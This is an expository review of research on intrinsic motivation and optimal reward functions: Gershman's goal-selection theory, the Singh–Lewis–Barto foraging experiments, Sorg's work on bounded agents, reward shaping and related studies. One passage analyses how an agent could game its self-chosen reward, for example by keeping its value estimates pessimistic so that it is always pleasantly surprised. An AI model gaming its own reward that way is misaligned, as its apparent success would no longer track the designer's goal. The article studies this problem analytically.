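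Some earlier systems reward an agent for both positive and negative errors, which can draw it toward disappointing outcomes. Gershman's formula avoids this but gives the agent no reason to recover a lost skill. If the agent's success at a goal has fallen and its estimate of that success hasn't, U is negative, and regaining the old level would only bring U back to zero. MAGELLAN's rule, by contrast, would send the agent back to practise.

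Gershman finds support for the theory in psychology. In a gambling experiment, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons could choose a key that always brought food or one that brought it half the time. They preferred the less generous key if a coloured light told them in advance whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimated the value of this option, so the good news kept surprising them. By contrast, people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid testing, which fits the formula if their estimates are too optimistic. The theory can explain either behaviour by assuming the right bias, so it needs independent measurements of what the animal or person expects. It helps that the pigeons' preference appears mainly when food comes long after the light, which is when Gershman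 would expect the estimates to be least accurate.

### Can the agent deceive itself?

An agent that chooses its own reward function could simply choose one that makes everything rewarding. Resistance to this is one of five criteria that Gershman proposes for a good subjective function:

| Criterion | Gershman's argument for expected prediction error |
|---|---|
| The agent covers many goals and doesn't cycle among a few | A goal loses its value once the agent has mastered it |
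| Coverage grows efficiently | Goals that are too easy or too hard bring no positive surprise |
| The agent can reuse its existing computations | Standard algorithms already calculate prediction errors |
| Self-deception doesn't pay | Constant reward becomes predictable, and slower learning lowers true value |
| Difficult choices about what the state includes don't matter | Gershman states this without a separate argument |

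The fifth claim is doubtful even in Gershman's setup, where goals are states, so an agent whose state doesn't include hunger can't choose being well fed as a goal.

The fourth is only partly right. If an agent gave every state a reward of 1, its return with γ = 0.9 would be 10. Once its estimate reached 10, its expected prediction error would be zero, as Gershman argues. But if it could then double the reward, the true value would rise to 20 and the prediction error would become positive again. In the basic version of the theory the agent can't do this, because the reward for reaching a goal is always 1. Gershman mentions that the theory could also let agents choose the weights in a reward function. That version would need a limit on how large the weights can be.

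An agent could also game the measure by keeping its expectations low. Suppose the agent in the maze knows the way out but halves all its estimates. The best route still looks best, so it still escapes in two steps and the true value is still 0.81. Its estimate is 0.405, so it gets a surprise of 0.405 every time. Gershman's reply that slower learning reduces true value applies only to an agent that is still looking for the exit. Gershman also considers a weighted version, V − (1 − α)V̂, with α between 0 and 1. This reduces the benefit of low expectations but removes it only at α = 1, when the agent just maximizes value. Lasting pessimism is also plausible, since Gershman's explanation of the pigeons depends on it. The measure is therefore hard to game by inflating rewards, at least in the basic version, but easier to game by lowering expectations.

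### Goals that people and language models choose

Children readily choose goals that make a task harder. In experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz that Gershman describes, four- and five-year-olds saw some pencils within easy reach on a wall and others that they had to jump for. Most took an easy one when an adult asked them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump when the adult invited them to play a game to get it. In a similar test, all the children walked straight to a box of stickers when told to get them, but most followed a spiral on the floor when told to play. The children pursued both kinds of goal efficiently. Wanting to find out how well they could jump would explain the extra effort, but they may simply have enjoyed jumping.

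*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a potion-making game. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients. The players didn't know that a test on all the potions would follow, and the people received no extra payment for learning the recipes.

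People got 40% of their chosen potions right during the game and 64% in the test. They chose a potion with only two ingredients 61% of the time, and many rehearsed the recipes in turn after learning them. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse in the test, because they tended to repeat potions they already knew how to make. An agent that chose goals by their true value would do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, chose goals most like people did and had a nearly perfect test score. An earlier study of the same human players concluded that learning progress drives people's choice of goals. Because the game offered only six goals, it can't show how people invent new ones.

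Language models can invent goals if researchers give them enough freedom. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected 13 copies of a coding assistant to a simulated body on an island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent spent 30 hours there without a task or a score, and kept notes in text files because its working memory was cleared every hour. The agents built towers, drew constellations with cubes and bowled with the rock. One set itself the challenge of hopping around a circle of eight cubes without touching the ground. Eight agents climbed the island's highest point, while one never reached a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures.

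Afterwards the researchers gave the agents four tasks, such as building the tallest tower they could in a fixed time. Agents that had spent time on the island generally did better than newcomers. When the researchers deleted the notes on a particular technique, performance fell on the task that needed it, so the benefit came at least partly from what the agents had written down. But no part of the system computed a reward for curiosity. Each agent had a file describing it as curious and easily bored, and the underlying model had already learned from human writing what people do for fun.

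## The optimal reward problem

Researchers mostly wrote these drives, bonuses and goal-setting rules by hand and then checked whether they helped. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto instead fixed a measure of success, had a computer try thousands of reward functions, and examined the reward functions of the most successful agents.

### The definition

A fitness function scores an agent's whole life with a single number, much as natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring. The agent never receives this number and learns only from its reward function. Singh and colleagues call a reward function optimal if it gives the agent the highest expected fitness:

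r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

"Arg max" picks out the reward function r that makes the following expression largest, and E stands for the average over everything left to chance. The can-collecting robot can illustrate the other symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent, including its learning algorithm | The robot's learning program |
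| R | The set of candidate reward functions | Every way of scoring cans, rescues and battery levels |
| P | The probabilities of the possible environments | How common each type of office is |
| M | One environment drawn from P | The office where a particular robot works |
| h | The history of one life | Everything that robot observes and does |
| F | The fitness function | The number of cans it collects |

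Suppose half the offices are small and half are large. The robot collects 900 cans over its working life in a small office and 100 in a large one under the first reward function, and 600 in either under the second. The averages are 500 and 600, so the second reward function is better, although the first would be better for a company that sold only to small offices.

Under this definition, the agent can be any program that uses reward to find good behaviour, and fitness can be any function of the agent's life. The definition does not specify how to search for r*. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate on a long list, and other researchers have since found faster methods.

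The set R must include a *fitness-based reward*, one that translates fitness directly into reward. If fitness is the number of children, this reward is +1 for each birth and 0 otherwise. For the robot, it is +1 for each can. A designer would normally use this reward, so it is the natural baseline for any other.

Sorg's dissertation *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), supervised by Singh and Lewis, restates the definition for designers of artificial agents. An ordinary reward function both evaluates the agent and guides its learning. Sorg uses the designer's objective, in place of fitness, to evaluate the agent, and lets the designer choose a different function to guide learning. Sorg also replaces the distribution of environments with a mathematically equivalent single environment that begins with a random draw. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on having language models write reward functions, still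 states its problem in essentially this form.

### Selection and learning

The definition involves two nested searches. In the inner search, an agent learns a policy over its lifetime that earns reward in its environment. In the outer search, evolution or a computer selects the reward functions that led to the highest fitness over whole lifetimes. The next agent inherits only the reward function, not what earlier agents learned.

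Singh and colleagues therefore expect the two searches to pick up different kinds of information. A reward function has to work in all the environments an agent might be born into, so it can reflect only what they have in common. Water relieves thirst everywhere, so an inborn reward for drinking is useful. The location of water varies, so the agent learns the route during its life and stores it in its value function instead of inheriting a reward for walking north.

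The agent's body and learning algorithm also stay the same from one environment to the next, so selection can fit the reward function to the agent's abilities and weaknesses as well as to the world.

Singh and colleagues scored each candidate reward function by running a new Q-learning agent for its full lifetime in a randomly drawn environment, recording its fitness, and averaging the results over many such runs. They tried several learning rates and rates of random action for each candidate and counted only the best combination, so that no reward function would score poorly merely because the settings didn't suit it.

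### Food and water

In the *hungry-thirsty* experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid. Walls with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. One corner has an endless supply of food and another has water. The food and water change corners only between lives. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink.

Eating relieves hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to the agent's fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so the agent has to keep going back for water.

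The trip between food and water is often long. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which later used a version of this world, puts the distance at 5 steps in the easiest layouts and 16 in the hardest. Even if every move succeeds, an agent that has just drunk has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of reaching food before it is thirsty again in the easiest layouts and a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) in the hardest.

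Each candidate reward function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 such functions, and this one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

As expected, the large rewards are for having eaten. But a hungry agent also loses 0.04 more per step when it is thirsty than when it isn't, although thirst is not part of the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty of this kind.

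Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell quickly on either side. Without a penalty, the agent can learn the value of water only by working backward from successful meals, which takes many trips. With too large a penalty, it stays near the water, because if it leaves and becomes thirsty, it is penalized all the way back. One of the experts whom Booth and colleagues watched designing rewards for this world noticed this problem. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much longer than the best one did, but the agent then ate too rarely.

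The other difference in the table probably means very little. The best function gives a reward of 1.0 if the agent is thirsty after a meal and 0.5 if it isn't, but the agent can't control which it gets. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at that moment by chance, in about one meal in ten. A meal is therefore worth 0.55 on average, whatever the agent does.

The experiment also did not really test the division of labour between selection and learning. The candidate reward functions depended only on hunger and thirst, so none could have rewarded the agent for being in a particular corner. The search did find that thirst should be penalised, and by how much.

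### Why plain rewards for eating did badly

Singh and colleagues distinguished two kinds of fitness-based reward. The simple kind gives a positive reward for having eaten and 0 at every other step. The more general kind can give any two values, such as 0.5 after a meal and −0.01 otherwise. The simple kind did very poorly, even though an agent that had already learned everything about its world would behave the same way under both, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

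The likely reason is that the agent's initial Q-learning estimates are all close to zero. If every hungry step carries a penalty of 0.01, any action the agent tries soon looks worse than the actions it hasn't tried, so it keeps trying new ones. If hungry steps carry no penalty, its estimates stay close to zero until it happens to eat, and it has no such reason to try something new. A small constant penalty therefore works like an exploration bonus, as long as the initial estimates are near zero.

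The thirst penalty goes further, because it gives the agent a hint about how to get food. Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers against such hints, because reward should communicate what a robot is to achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for people who write rewards by hand, since they found their own successful reward functions through an extensive search.

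An experiment by Booth and colleagues supports the warning. They asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward function for the hungry-thirsty world. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward for eating, but 97% of the participants added other rewards, and 53% submitted a function under which the best policy was wrong in at least one layout. Most participants rated how good each condition seemed in itself, without considering how the rewards would add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made standing at the water and drinking forever the best policy.

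Another participant's function worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but kept the agent at the water when they were in opposite corners. It therefore suited some of the environments in P but not all. Researchers have since used the same world to test tools that help designers avoid such mistakes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports an 11-person study in which people chose effective reward functions more often when they could see a score showing how well each function matched an expert's preferences.

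### Boxes that start out empty

A penalty for thirst fits Hull's theory, since thirst is a bodily need. The *boxes* experiment tested whether selection could also produce a reward for behavior that looks like play.

The grid is the same, but two of its corners now contain boxes. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The agent must eat any food inside while the box is half-open, because the food then escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step, and closing refills it. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness.

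Singh and colleagues ran the experiment under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. During that first half of its life, the agent could not directly increase its fitness, much like a child at play.

The 54,000 candidate reward functions depended on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of each box. For each condition, Singh and colleagues list the best function they found and the best fitness-based one:

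| Agent | Boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate | Both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate | One open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
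| Hungry | One closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the step condition, the best reward function gives a hungry agent −0.05 on most steps but −0.01 when a box is half-open. A box is half-open only just after the agent opens it, so opening one earns 0.04 more than any other action. This difference is enough to make the agent learn the way to the boxes and open them while they are still empty.

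Under the fitness-based reward, the same agent loses 0.01 at every step of the first half of its life, whatever it does. With γ = 0.99, the value of every action approaches −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so even after 10,000 steps the agent has no reason to prefer opening a box to walking into a wall. When food arrives, it has to learn from scratch, and its rate of eating rises only gradually. The agent with the best reward function eats at a nearly constant rate almost as soon as the boxes fill.

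It also learns to run back and forth between the two boxes. An open box takes 10 steps to close on average, and the trip to the other box is usually shorter than that, so running is more productive than waiting. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box. But as in the hungry-thirsty world, the reward had to be balanced, because agents with some reward functions kept both boxes open even more often and ate less as a result.

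The reward for opening boxes can't be a secondary reward, because the agent has it before it has ever found food in a box. Singh and colleagues selected this reward using lives in which food always appeared in the boxes later, which is why it is useful. They explain animal curiosity the same way. The agent would still be rewarded for opening boxes in an environment where they never filled, even though the reward would be useless there.

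Singh and colleagues expected rewards for handling the boxes to appear in both conditions, but more strikingly in the step condition. The behaviour is more striking there, since the agent opens empty boxes, but the reward is smaller. A half-open box is worth 0.04 more than the other hungry states in the step condition, compared with between 0.11 and 0.25 more in the constant condition. The search apparently favoured a strong reward for opening boxes even when food was always one step away and no period of play was needed.

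### Are intrinsic and extrinsic rewards different in kind?

The same search produced the rewards for eating and for opening boxes, and the same learning algorithm used both. Singh and colleagues conclude that "there are no hard and fast features" that distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Rewarded behaviours vary in how directly they relate to fitness. Barto and colleagues later described a continuum based on the "directness and complexity" of that relationship.

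On this view, sex is near the extrinsic end because it leads to offspring fairly directly, while childhood play is near the intrinsic end. Strictly speaking, though, every primary reward is a stand-in for evolutionary success. Even eating, the standard example of an extrinsic reward, matters to evolution only because it helps an animal survive and reproduce.

The experiments fit this conclusion less well than they seem to. The 2009 paper describes the thirst penalty as an emergent *extrinsic* reward and the reward for opening boxes as an emergent *intrinsic* one. But opening a box comes one step before a meal, whereas a drink may come 16 steps before. Judged by directness, opening a box should be the more extrinsic of the two, at least in the constant condition. The labels seem to come from thirst being a familiar bodily need and opening boxes resembling play. Directness may therefore describe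 how these rewards contribute to fitness without explaining how psychologists classify them.

Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, draws a sharper line. Baldassarre agrees that both kinds of reward are primary and that both involve processes inside the animal, but separates them by four features. The last column shows how the reward for opening boxes compares:

| Feature | Extrinsic | Typical intrinsic | Opening boxes |
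|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Gaining food and other resources | Gaining knowledge and skills | Both |
| What the critic measures | The body or its surroundings | What the brain has learned | The state of the boxes |
| When it becomes useful | At once | Later | At once in the constant condition, later in the step condition |
| How it fades | Stops when a need is met, then returns | Stops for good once the agent has learned | Doesn't fade |

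The reward for opening boxes isn't clearly intrinsic or extrinsic, which gives some support to the idea of a continuum. Baldassarre also allows for mixed cases. Empowerment, for example, helps an agent acquire skills but measures what its actions can do, not what it has learned.

However, the boxes experiment couldn't have produced the kind of reward that Baldassarre considers most typically intrinsic, because none of the 54,000 candidates depended on the agent's knowledge, prediction errors or learning progress. A second experiment in the journal paper, about a bird foraging for worms, included a reward for actions the agent hadn't taken recently, and the search gave it a large weight. This reward depends on the agent's memory but doesn't measure learning.

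Singh and colleagues' claim is convincing as an account of where rewards come from. Selection can favour a reward for food and a reward for curiosity for the same reason. But the two can still work differently inside the agent. A critic that monitors learning needs access to the agent's own predictions or skills, while a critic for food does not.

### How much the experiments prove

Singh and colleagues point out that the selected reward function, r*, was bound to do at least as well as the fitness-based one, because r* is defined as the best of a set that includes the fitness-based reward. Sorg adds that the guarantee disappears if a designer leaves that reward out of the set. When the guarantee holds, the better performance of r* isn't itself evidence for anything, but the experiments could show how large the advantage is and what r* rewards.

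Even the guarantee holds only if the search measures fitness exactly. With thousands of candidates and a limited number of simulated lives, the highest score is partly due to luck. Metoyer saw this in a search over drives, where all three finalists from one search method scored lower when retrained with new random seeds. Averaging over many lives reduces the problem, and Singh and colleagues used 200 environments in the boxes experiment. They do not claim to have found the true optimum. Luck is unlikely to explain the results in the hungry-thirsty world, where many reward functions beat the fitness-based ones throughout the agent's life.

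The content of the winning functions is harder to interpret because the researchers helped shape it. They decided which features a reward could depend on, and they chose the values to test in the boxes world after trying various reward functions there. They also experimentally adjusted the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would be worthwhile. A small grid with two boxes can show that selection can produce a reward for something like play, but not that animals came to enjoy playing this way.

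Booth and colleagues tested how far the hungry-thirsty result depends on the particular agent. They ran 5,196 reward functions in a version of the world where each agent had 2,000 episodes of 200 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in the original, the best function was a fitness-based reward that gave −0.05 for being hungry and 0.5 for having eaten. Unlike the original optimum, it didn't penalize thirst. Two differences may help explain this. These agents had 400,000 steps to learn in, over five times as many as the original agents, so they had less need of a thirst penalty to guide them to water. The candidates also included no penalty between 0 and 0.05, so the original optimum of 0.04 wasn't available.

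The results depended heavily on the agent. Under one reward function, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 spent between 5,000 and 20,000 steps free of hunger, while agents with a discount factor of 0.8 spent between 87,000 and 102,000. Booth and colleagues also ranked all the functions under each setting and compared the rankings using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The measure was 0.07 between these two discount factors and 0.11 between two learning rates. In a smaller test of 107 functions with four learning algorithms, the plain reward for eating was best for two of the algorithms.

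Booth and colleagues treat this as overfitting, because a reward function tuned to one algorithm gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in comparisons. Under Singh and colleagues' definition it is expected, since the optimal reward function is always optimal for a given agent A. But it limits what one can infer from an optimal reward function. The penalty of 0.04 reflects how much a particular Q-learner gains from a hint about water in a lifetime of 75,000 steps, not how important water is in that world.

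Sorg shows the same dependence in a single world by varying only the length of the agent's life. The agent can eat worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or carry a worm across the grid and use it to catch a fish worth 1.0. Worms are easy to find, but learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. For lives shorter than that, the best reward function gives a small reward for worms and nothing for fish. For lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it rewards worms highly and punishes eating fish, reversing the designer's preferences, because the agent could learn to fish but wouldn't have enough time left to benefit. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, it rewards fish and punishes worms, so that the agent doesn't eat its bait.

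For comparison, Sorg also trained agents on the designer's own values plus the constant that worked best for each length of life. These agents did worse at every length and were better off eating worms until their lives lasted about 40,000 steps. Agents that acted at random more often needed longer lives before the best reward function favoured fish, because a random action on the way to the water could make them eat the worm.

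## Why a limited agent can do better with a different reward

Besides a short life, an agent's limits may include planning only a few steps ahead, lacking a useful sensor or learning a faulty model of its world. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that designers should often give such *bounded agents* goals that differ from the designers' own, and that the best goals depend on the kind of limit.

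A different reward can help a limited agent even if the agent can't maximize it. The agent only has to do better by the designer's measure than it would by pursuing the designer's reward directly. This matters because an agent too weak to maximize the designer's reward will probably be too weak to maximize another one.

### Six kinds of agent

Sorg and colleagues compare six agents. The designer can use the designer's objective as the reward, or select whichever reward leads to the best results by that objective. In both cases, the rest of the design, such as planning depth and learning rate, can be fixed in advance, the best that the available computer can run, or the best imaginable:

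| Reward | Design fixed in advance | Best design within the limits | Best design without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective | Conventional agent | Best affordable conventional agent | Ideal conventional agent |
| Selected reward | Conventional agent with a better reward | Best affordable agent of any kind | Ideal agent of any kind |

As long as the designer's objective is one of the candidate rewards, performance can't get worse from left to right or from top to bottom, because each search includes every option available in the cell before it. For the middle column, Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments, the best agent with a selected reward that can run within the given limits does strictly better than the best such agent with the designer's objective.

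They also conjecture that the benefit disappears in the right-hand column, because an unbounded agent can already do as well as possible with the designer's objective. Sorg later stated this as a fact. It follows from the definitions, since the unlimited set contains every possible rule for choosing actions, including the best one.

Finding the best agent design possible within the given limits is usually impractical, so the experiments compare agents from the left-hand column. These comparisons can show that a different reward helps a particular limited agent, but not that it helps more than improving the agent in another way.

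### The hidden worm

Singh and colleagues placed a simulated bird on a 3-by-3 grid in which each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. Eating it raises the bird's fitness by 1, and a new worm immediately appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The bird lives for 10,000 steps. It knows its location and whether it is hungry, but it can see the worm only when standing on it.

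The bird learns a model of its world by counting. If a move has led to a worm one time in four, the bird estimates a 25% chance. Before each step, it works out the best plan according to this model, looking as far ahead as necessary. But it treats its current observation as a complete description of the world, so the model can't represent that the bird has just emptied a corridor.

The candidate rewards combined eating with recency:

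r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The recency term is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. These were the average results in 200 environments:

| Reward | Weight on eating (β₁) | Weight on recency (β₂) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
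| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The bird with the fitness-based reward wanders until it happens to eat a worm at the end of a corridor. Its model then predicts food there, so it keeps going back. But the next worm is always somewhere else, and it stays there until the bird eats it. Each empty visit lowers the bird's estimate of the chance of food in that corridor, for example from 1 in 1 to 1 in 2 and then 1 in 3, but never to zero. Since the model predicts no food where the bird has never found any, the empty corridor still looks best and the bird keeps returning to it, whereas a bird that moves at random gets out.

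The recency reward makes repeated moves so unrewarding that the bird leaves and searches the corridors systematically, even though its model is still faulty. The bird still needs the small reward for eating, because otherwise it would eat a worm only as a form of exploration. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, and the weight on recency is nearly seven times the weight on eating, although the designer cares only about worms. The recency reward never fades, which suits a world where the worm keeps moving.

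Sorg and colleagues also compared the bird with an agent that tracks its beliefs by remembering which corridor ends it has checked since its last meal. After eating, this agent knows that the worm must be in one of two places, and if the first is empty, it goes to the other. Over 200,000 steps, it ate a worm about every 9 steps, compared with every 13 for the bird with the selected reward and every 167 for random movement. The bird with the fitness-based reward averaged fewer than two worms over the whole run.

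Repairing the agent therefore worked better than changing its reward, but planning with beliefs takes more computation because the agent has many more situations to consider. The comparison also makes the selected reward look somewhat better than it is, because that reward gives the bird information about its past that its own model lacks. To calculate recency, the critic has to record when the bird last took each action in each state.

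### Planning a few steps ahead

In a second version of the task, the bird can see the worm from anywhere but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. The longest trip between corridor ends takes six moves. The bird then has to eat, and the reward arrives one step later, so it needs a planning depth of 8 to foresee a meal from anywhere.

At depth 0 the bird acts at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 or more, the reward for eating alone produces the best possible behaviour. At depths in between, a worm may be too far away to appear in any plan. With the reward for eating alone, every plan then looks worthless and the bird chooses at random. The recency reward keeps it moving through the corridors until a worm comes within range. In some cases the bird with the recency reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further ahead with the reward for eating alone.

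Sorg and colleagues expect that, with other kinds of limit too, a different reward helps most when an agent is moderately limited, and not at all when it is unbounded or too limited to use the reward. Their experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm partly fits this pattern. The arm had to swing its tip above a line, and rewarding the tip's height helped unless the agent's value function was extremely coarse. From many starting points, changing the reward also helped more than changing how finely the value function divided up the arm's positions and speeds. This is some evidence that improving the reward can help more than further adjusting the agent.

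### Avoiding what the model gets wrong

An agent with a different limit needs a different reward. In another of their experiments, a dark room covers two squares in the middle of the grid, and the bird's location sensor can't distinguish them. The worm alternates between the two right-hand corners. When the bird is rewarded only for eating, it repeatedly enters and leaves the dark room on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

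The best reward function for this bird heavily penalized moves that its model predicted badly. The bird learned to take the long way around and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when it was rewarded only for eating. The best route that avoids the room yields 0.0903.

This penalty is the opposite of a curiosity bonus for prediction error, which would have rewarded the bird for going into the room. Seeking out errors makes sense if the agent can learn from them, but this bird's sensor and model prevent it from learning how to cross. The penalty also separates a bad model from chance, because it averages positive and negative errors, and these cancel out when the model gives a random event the right probability. If the bird gives heads a probability of 0.5 in a fair coin toss, for example, its errors are +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero.

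Sorg and colleagues then used the same reward function in a world where a large fan blows the bird away from the worm. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, almost as many as with a reward selected for that world (0.0806) and more than twice as many as with a reward only for eating (0.0335). This suggests that the reward compensated for a general weakness in the agent's modelling, although two small grids are limited evidence.

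### Why reward shaping can't free the bird

Designers had been giving agents extra rewards long before this work, a practice known as *reward shaping*. It can easily go wrong. Sorg recounts how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal, and it rode in circles when they didn't also punish it for riding away.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to prevent this. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the usual reward plus

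F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the cyclist can move between a far square with potential 1 and a near square with potential 2. Riding to the near square earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and riding back earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. After discounting, the round trip earns 0.8 + 0.9 × (−1.1) = −0.19. Staying on the far square for two steps also earns −0.19, so riding back and forth has no advantage over staying put.

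Over a whole life, every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. The total effect on the return is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change.

Because of that guarantee, shaping can't help the bird in the hidden-worm example. The bird already returns to the empty corridor because that is the best plan under its reward and model. Potentials based on what it observes would change the value of every plan from a given state by the same amount, so the bird would make the same choices unless it had a reward that changed which plan was best.

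Shaping can help an agent whose only limit is planning depth. If a plan stops after H steps, the shaping rewards add up to γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), so the agent gets credit for the state where the plan ends. If each potential equals the true value of its state, this credit makes up exactly for the rewards the plan leaves out. Even an agent that planned only one step ahead would then act optimally, so shaping could fully solve the visible-worm task. Unlike the recency reward, though, this requires the designer to know the true values, which amounts to having already solved the task.

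Sorg also found that shaping is not always enough for agents that plan by sampling possible futures at random. Sampling causes errors throughout a plan. Potentials can correct only for where the plan ends, but a general reward function can depend on the whole path.

For Q-learning agents, shaping has only a temporary effect. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates. Experience gradually overrides those estimates. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping would therefore have helped in their boxes experiment only if its effect had lasted through the 10,000 steps without food.

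### Why evolution rewards eating and sex

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) make a parallel argument about human desires in *Information, evolution and utility*. They ask why people want food and sex if evolutionary success depends only on descendants. They call what a person tries to maximize *utility*, so it plays the role of reward. They show that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by valuing descendants alone.

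Nobody is born with that understanding. People would need to know, for example, that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a birth, and how vitamin A affects the body. Mutations can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but building knowledge of nutrition into a brain is much harder for evolution. A liking for carrots can produce much of the same behaviour without that knowledge.

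In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, an animal decides whether to eat something. It survives with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't, and it has an imperfect estimate of each. Survival has a utility of 1, and evolution can add a utility y for the act of eating. The animal eats if its estimate of p, plus y, is greater than its estimate of q.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal always knows it. The true value of q is 1/3, but the animal's estimate is a random number between 0 and 1. An animal with no utility for eating survives 50% of the time. The best value of y is 1/3, which raises survival to about 52.5%. An animal that knew q would survive 55.6% of the time without any utility for eating. As with the bird, a different goal makes up for part of what the animal doesn't know, but knowing it would be better.

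The general rule is that y should correct the animal's mistakes in close decisions:

E[p − q | estimated p − estimated q = −y] = 0

The animal should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating really are equally good on average. The best utility for an action therefore doesn't measure how valuable the action is. Courtship may be essential for reproduction, but it needs no utility of its own if an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it.

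The result depends on the animal interpreting all its evidence by one fixed rule. If it could weigh each kind of evidence correctly, the best y would be zero. The model also covers only a single decision, with no learning from reward. Samuelson and Swinkels cite a complementary argument by the economist Robson that does involve learning. Robson argues that an animal has too few offspring to learn from them which foods are good, but can learn much faster if nutrients are rewarding in themselves. The agents in the boxes world had a similar problem when their only reward was for meals and none had arrived yet.

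SFU's seminar abstract *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* gives a more optimistic version, in which an individual can choose optimally if evolution supplies the desire for food and the individual knows where to find it locally. Singh and colleagues proposed the same division of labour between selection and learning. But in Samuelson and Swinkels' example, the animal still makes mistakes because neither evolution nor the individual supplies the missing information about q.

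### Counting the cost of the search

The foraging results don't count the computing time spent finding the better reward. The researchers simulated many lives to compare candidate rewards, and a designer could have used that time for deeper planning instead. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes two claims. *Weak mitigation* means that a limited agent does better with some other reward than with the designer's objective. *Strong mitigation* means that the agent still does better when the search for that reward and the agent's planning share the same computing budget.

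To test the stronger claim, they divided an agent into two parts. One part plans and acts. The other, the critic-agent, receives the designer's reward and uses it to choose or adjust the first part's reward function, in one version by following a gradient.

Their first test was a small foraging world with agents that planned between 3 and 11 steps ahead. Agents with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision did better when they planned less deeply and spent some of their time learning a reward. With more time, they did better when they spent all of it planning with the designer's reward. A conventional agent that planned 11 steps ahead acted optimally. The advantage of a different reward disappeared as the limit loosened, as Sorg and colleagues had conjectured.

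The same approach worked in the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions on a standard board. The designer's reward gave the agent one point for winning, half a point for drawing and nothing for losing. The critic-agent learned how much reward to give for having a piece on each square. At the most demanding planning settings, learning the reward nearly doubled the time per move. But with the same time per move, the agent that learned its reward got better results than the one that didn't, even though it planned less. All the games were against the same computer opponent, so the learned rewards may partly reflect that opponent's weaknesses.

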